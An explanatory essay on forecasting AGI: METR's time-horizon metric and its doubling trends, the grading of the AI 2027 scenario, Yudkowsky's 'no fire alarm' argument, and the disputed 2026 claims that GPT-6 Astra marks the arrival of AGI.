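METR tried to replace the brain as a reference point with a measure of what AI systems can do. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a test easy enough for a 2019 model can't measure a 2025 model, so nobody could plot both on one line. METR solved this by combining three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a programmer a few seconds to research problems that take a day, and putting them on one scale by timing skilled people.

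METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, and H the 50% horizon. The number β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. Setting p to 80% gives a horizon of H/4^(1/β), so if β is 0.86, which is about what the early results implied, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. On the same curve the 99% horizon would be about a two-hundredth. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then be that reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes.

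If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

Ziegler and colleagues found a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models of March 2025, and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 6 hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a horizon of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Ziegler and colleagues had noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but a reader who used their seven-month figure would have expected less than a quarter of the reported horizon.

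Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar acceleration in several other measures, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that the acceleration may be limited to work such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a large share of companies' computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

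The measurements are less exact than the smooth line suggests. In January 2026, METR (2026) changed some of its tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. Over two years, the horizon grows about 100-fold at the slower rate and about 290-fold at the faster one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about a year of progress.

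### Benchmark tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon measures almost nothing of substance. A program scores the tasks, so they need little judgment. METR acknowledges that they also involve no colleagues or rivals, few limits on resources and few mistakes that would have serious consequences in real life. Witkin adds that the people whose times define the scale were few and unrepresentative.

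METR's update of November 2026 included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most definitions of AGI include this kind of judgment, so the time horizon on checkable tasks may considerably overstate progress towards AGI.

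In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a more precise objection, using records of real work inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the difference was expected, because METR's times are for skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast.

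A 33-fold difference is only about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate. Naam's stronger point is that the horizon on real tasks is growing much more slowly than the one on benchmarks. On this point, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can fit METR's kind of curve to each month's two figures, but with only two points per curve the results are rough.

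| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this reading, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Vague instructions and broken tools can spoil a short task as easily as a long one, which may be what keeps the 80% horizon low. Naam is right about reliable work, which a company would need from AI before it could dismiss its human researchers. The people who see rapid progress are right about work where a 50% success rate is good enough because somebody checks the result.

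### How long a horizon is long enough

To get a date from the time horizon, a forecaster has to decide what task length would amount to full automation, which is a new form of Yudkowsky's question about the threshold. The table starts from METR's May 2026 figure of 3.1 hours for the 80% horizon and counts 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Horizon required | Reached if it doubles every 3.6 months | Reached if it doubles every 7 months |
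|---|---|---|
| One month of work | early 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| One year of work | early 2029 | autumn 2031 |
| Three years of work | summer 2029 | autumn 2032 |

The doubling time matters more here than the threshold. Both columns assume a constant doubling time, but some forecasters expect it to shorten, since a person who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new skills. Others doubt that any finite horizon on such tasks would amount to AGI. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study revealed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong.

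The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used this method in its model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With simple exponential growth and his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the arrival date forward by about six months. Readers can see exactly where the author's opinion enters such a model, but the date still depends on that opinion.

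### What AI 2027 predicted

In April 2025 the same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with several co-authors as a successor to his 2021 story. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenario that played events all the way through. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. Its systems take over all coding early in 2027, research accelerates, and superintelligence follows within the year.

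The year in the title was earlier than the authors' medians. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the writing, but he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median. If a person gives 15% to the years up to 2026, 20% to 2027, 16% to 2028 and the rest to later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total does not pass 50% until the end of 2028. The co-authors had later medians, and one of them suggested reading the story as faster than about 80% of the futures they considered possible. According to Longterm Wiki, when the group published new, later medians, several newspapers compared them with the old most likely year, which made the change look larger than it was.

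AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events in early 2026 and put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion in 2025 | about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
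| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months among the top American companies |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them as personal assistants | Largely right |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories first, because 7 of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group also found a mistake in a graph of time horizons it had published. Progress in time horizons ran at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the group's model actually implied.

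By August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70–90%. Progress had sped up, but the group had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, one of which had done badly. Part of the improvement may come from that change. The group also recorded a clear miss on the story's prediction that China's leaders would bring the country's AI companies together into one national effort in mid-2026, since nothing of the kind seemed to have happened.

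### Dates that moved later and then earlier

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new version of its calculation, the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had. The date moved mainly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

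By April 2026 these forecasts had moved earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because new models had stayed on the faster trend and METR's revised tasks had made that trend look even faster. The group's August update changed little.

On November 5, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts, in which all of the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was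 the earliest in the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

They took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put real progress five months ahead of their 2027 story. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, and these put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is the least trustworthy because it comes from rare runs of a model that had just failed a test, and the group could not settle why it had failed.

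The estimate behind the change is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2, which would have surprised few people. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who said the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration will last only as long as the spending keeps growing.

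### What a dated scenario does against hindsight

Kokotajlo's group describes a four-step method: write down a detailed scenario, wait, check whether it matches what is happening, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the scenario. The written record protects against the false memories that Fischhoff and Beyth found after Nixon's trips. The text gives $18 billion as the expected revenue for 2025, so nobody on the team can now misremember having expected more or less.

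The third step separates what happens from when it happens. Stretching the timeline can fix a story that has the right events in the wrong months, but no change of speed will fix one when events have gone in another direction, as with the national effort in China. Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations had no intermediate events of this kind, so a reader in 2015 could check the price of computers but had little way to tell whether progress toward machine intelligence was on schedule.

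A written forecast still leaves room for judgment after the event. The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions in *AI 2027*, chooses how to average the results, and decided which predictions to drop in August. It has also changed its main milestone from an AI that can replace a company's programmers to one that can replace its researchers, so the announcement that the explosion will happen "in 2027 after all" does not refer to quite the same event as the spring forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the forecasters and the AI companies test influential models, as already happens with climate models. The AI Futures Project has at least made such testing possible by publishing its predictions and its model.

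The reactions to METR's study show why a numerical forecast is easier to check for hindsight bias. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Thezvi was surprised that so many people were surprised by the result, and wrote that it had "obviously" been happening. He may well have expected it, but a reader can't tell from the remark, because a person with hindsight bias would write the same thing. The 4%, by contrast, was calculated from settings that Kokotajlo had published in August.

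## Whether the arrival can be recognised when it happens

Readers of METR's November study of Anthropic disagreed about whether it showed that AGI was near. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that such disagreements would continue until AGI existed. He wrote that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event that would make everyone accept that AGI was close and let them act without embarrassment.

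### Why Yudkowsky expected no fire alarm

Yudkowsky took the idea from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. If each of the three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), rather than the 38% observed.

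The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened. Each person glances at the others, who are also trying to look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works by removing the embarrassment of leaving, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false.

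Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the signs of AGI would always be open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion, people learned both that computers had improved and that chess required less general intelligence than they had supposed. Machines will tend to succeed first at the impressive tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a skeptic can always explain the successes away.

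Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming, because they judge the distance by how hard their work feels with present tools, and most don't know what the leading project knows. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Language models reached about 90% by the end of 2019, not long after the two years were up.

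The expected wait for an event can stay the same until the event happens. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1 expects to need 20 rolls at the start, and still expects to need 20 just before the roll that succeeds. If the missing discoveries arrive like that, "20 years away" may be a reasonable estimate even in the last year before AGI. The comparison fails to the extent that progress is cumulative and measurable, because the expected wait should then shrink. AI has advanced both through steady growth in computing and through new methods, such as the transformer, that few people expected.

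Yudkowsky added that signs look clear afterwards because people then know which ones mattered, much as Wohlstetter had argued about Pearl Harbor. Yudkowsky accepted that insiders might sometimes forecast a year or two ahead.

### Whether anything has served as an alarm

Grace (2021) objected that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm rang as well. Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. In her view, the fear of looking foolish slows this process but does not stop it, so the lack of an alarm matters less than Yudkowsky supposed.

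Research on bystanders is also more encouraging than the smoke experiment suggests. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, where at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time. Intervention was most likely when many people were present. But a fight is easy to recognize, while smoke might be steam, and Yudkowsky's argument concerns ambiguous signs.

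Benchmarks have not worked as alarms for AGI so far. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once expected to show that AGI was imminent. Its example of a possible alarm was an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people agreed in advance on what that would mean. AI has since reached gold-medal level, but people had not agreed on what it would mean.

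A benchmark can also give very little warning. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that two of the leading models of spring 2026 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. Anyone waiting for a good score on that test had at most a few months' notice.

ChatGPT is a better candidate, since its release made far more people aware of AI and led many of them to work on safety. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a complete shutdown. But the newsletter post *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* treated both as adding to AI hype. People disagreed about whether the danger was exaggerated, which fits Yudkowsky's description of smoke.

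Governments reacted too, though not consistently. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries signed a declaration that AI might cause catastrophic harm. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, review of new models before release was still voluntary in the United States, and the European Union had no such review. Yet some companies had become more cautious. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown.

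Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the matter. Grace's account better fits how people reacted, because concern grew, receded in places and grew again without any agreed signal. Yudkowsky also expected people to feel free to say AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it arrived. Many were saying so by 2023, but nobody can tell whether that was early or late until AGI arrives.

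### The claims of September 2026

Yudkowsky's one exception to his rule was a working AGI, which he thought would itself be an alarm. The argument over Astra suggests that even then, people might not agree that AGI had arrived.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch on September 3 that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials made no such claim.

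Brockman explained his vagueness in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI's founders had expected a definite moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, and he said "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere between the previous model and the next one.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was more definite and wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to discount his word but doesn't show that he was wrong. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that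 OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way.

The AGI Society replied that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It checked Astra against tests proposed since Turing's and found that nobody had tried several of them on the model. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, published within days of these announcements, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped check the proof.

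### How the verdict depends on the definition

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating business processes. Neither score compares Astra directly with people, but a model that fails more than half of the second test has not obviously met the charter's standard.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to using economically valuable work as the standard. She said that whether work counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. The threshold might therefore move as machines approach it, since work that AI makes almost free may no longer count as economically valuable.

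AGI may already be several years old if breadth is the criterion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that it had already arrived, because language models could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that people confuse generality with skill. The first large language models were general even though they could barely write, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

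Others require both breadth and a high level of skill. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, set an easier standard in November in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked whether an AI was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do on a computer. That standard leaves out physical work and most whole jobs.

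Mollick's answer for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost". Asked to start a business, the model considered 22 ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, though he stopped it before it tried to run the company. Its research paper on the cost of registering a company was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

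ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It still did not call Astra AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real situations.

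Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, also cares about efficient learning, but he includes what a system learned from before it was tested. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. ARC Prize counts only the moves a player makes in a new game, which favors Astra because it leaves out earlier training. A twenty-year-old has heard perhaps a few hundred million words, while large language models have trained on more than ten trillion, tens of thousands of times as many.

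The case that AGI has arrived is weakest when judged by physical skill. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, without naming a system. According to El Cronista, Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old. LeCun's driving example is also about how quickly people learn, and that point holds even if one objects that physical skill can't be essential to intelligence because a paralyzed mathematician is still intelligent.

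### Dating the arrival afterwards

If historians can choose the date of arrival, their choice can change which old forecasts look good. The table compares three forecasts from earlier decades with three possible arrival dates. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay suggests the first date, Brockman suggests the second, and the third is an arbitrary later year.

| Forecast (year with a 50% chance) | Arrival in 2023 | Arrival in 2026 | Arrival in 2040 |
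|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 (2028) | 5 years too late | 2 years too late | 12 years too early |
| Cotra, 2020 (about 2053) | 30 years too late | 27 years too late | 13 years too late |
| AI researchers, 2016 (2061) | 38 years too late | 35 years too late | 21 years too late |

With either of the first two dates, Legg's forecast is 25 years closer than Cotra's. With 2040, the two are almost equally far off. (These are medians, so a gap of some years is not necessarily a mistake.)

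Forecasters have even more room to claim success if they can also choose the definition. Suppose that AI meets five reasonable definitions in 2023, 2026, 2030, 2035 and 2040, and that a forecast counts as right if it is within two years. Then anyone who named a year from 2021 to 2042 could later claim success under at least one definition, and a critic could cite another under which the same forecast failed.

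A fairer method is to score each forecast by its author's definition. The researchers of 2016 forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical work, so nothing Astra does on a computer can show that they were wrong, whatever Huang calls it.

Brockman's remark was a forecast of what people will say in a few years. It could come true because OpenAI and Nvidia repeat the date often enough. Once people settle on a date, hindsight bias may also lead them to remember expecting it.

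### Criteria fixed in advance

Forecasters can limit this freedom by writing down beforehand what will count as AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its mind after Astra's result. LeCun had used the example of the teenage driver since at least 2022. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage went further by choosing ten very different tasks and agreeing that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

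Even a precise test can leave out a detail that decides the result. Suppose two people had bet on whether a model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. In the standard set-up, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. In the other set-up, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so both people could claim to have won. ARC Prize now publishes both results, but it also wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, a condition Astra had not yet met.

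Choosing the best run adds to the problem. Live Science reports that OpenAI's announcement gave a score of 98.6% in a draft and 99.9% at launch. ARC Prize lists both scores, at different reasoning settings, so OpenAI may simply have replaced one run with a better one. The difference is tiny, but it could decide a bet with a threshold of 99%.

Other criteria still need a judge. Marcus and Brundage's tasks include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and people will disagree about whether a machine has done that. A criterion also has to specify whether one system must do everything or several may share the work, as OpenAI's models did with the proof about fluid flow. Even when a test is demanding, someone has to run it to find out whether AI can pass.

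The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these difficulties by asking when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. That question will have a clear answer, but it will be the date when experts accept AGI, which may be well after AGI arrives. Most people took almost five years to accept that the Wrights had flown.

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a strong financial reason to settle whether AGI had arrived, because their contract attached legal consequences to a declaration of AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Brockman said that AGI was no longer a trigger in the contract by the time OpenAI released Astra, so no panel had to rule on whether Astra qualified.
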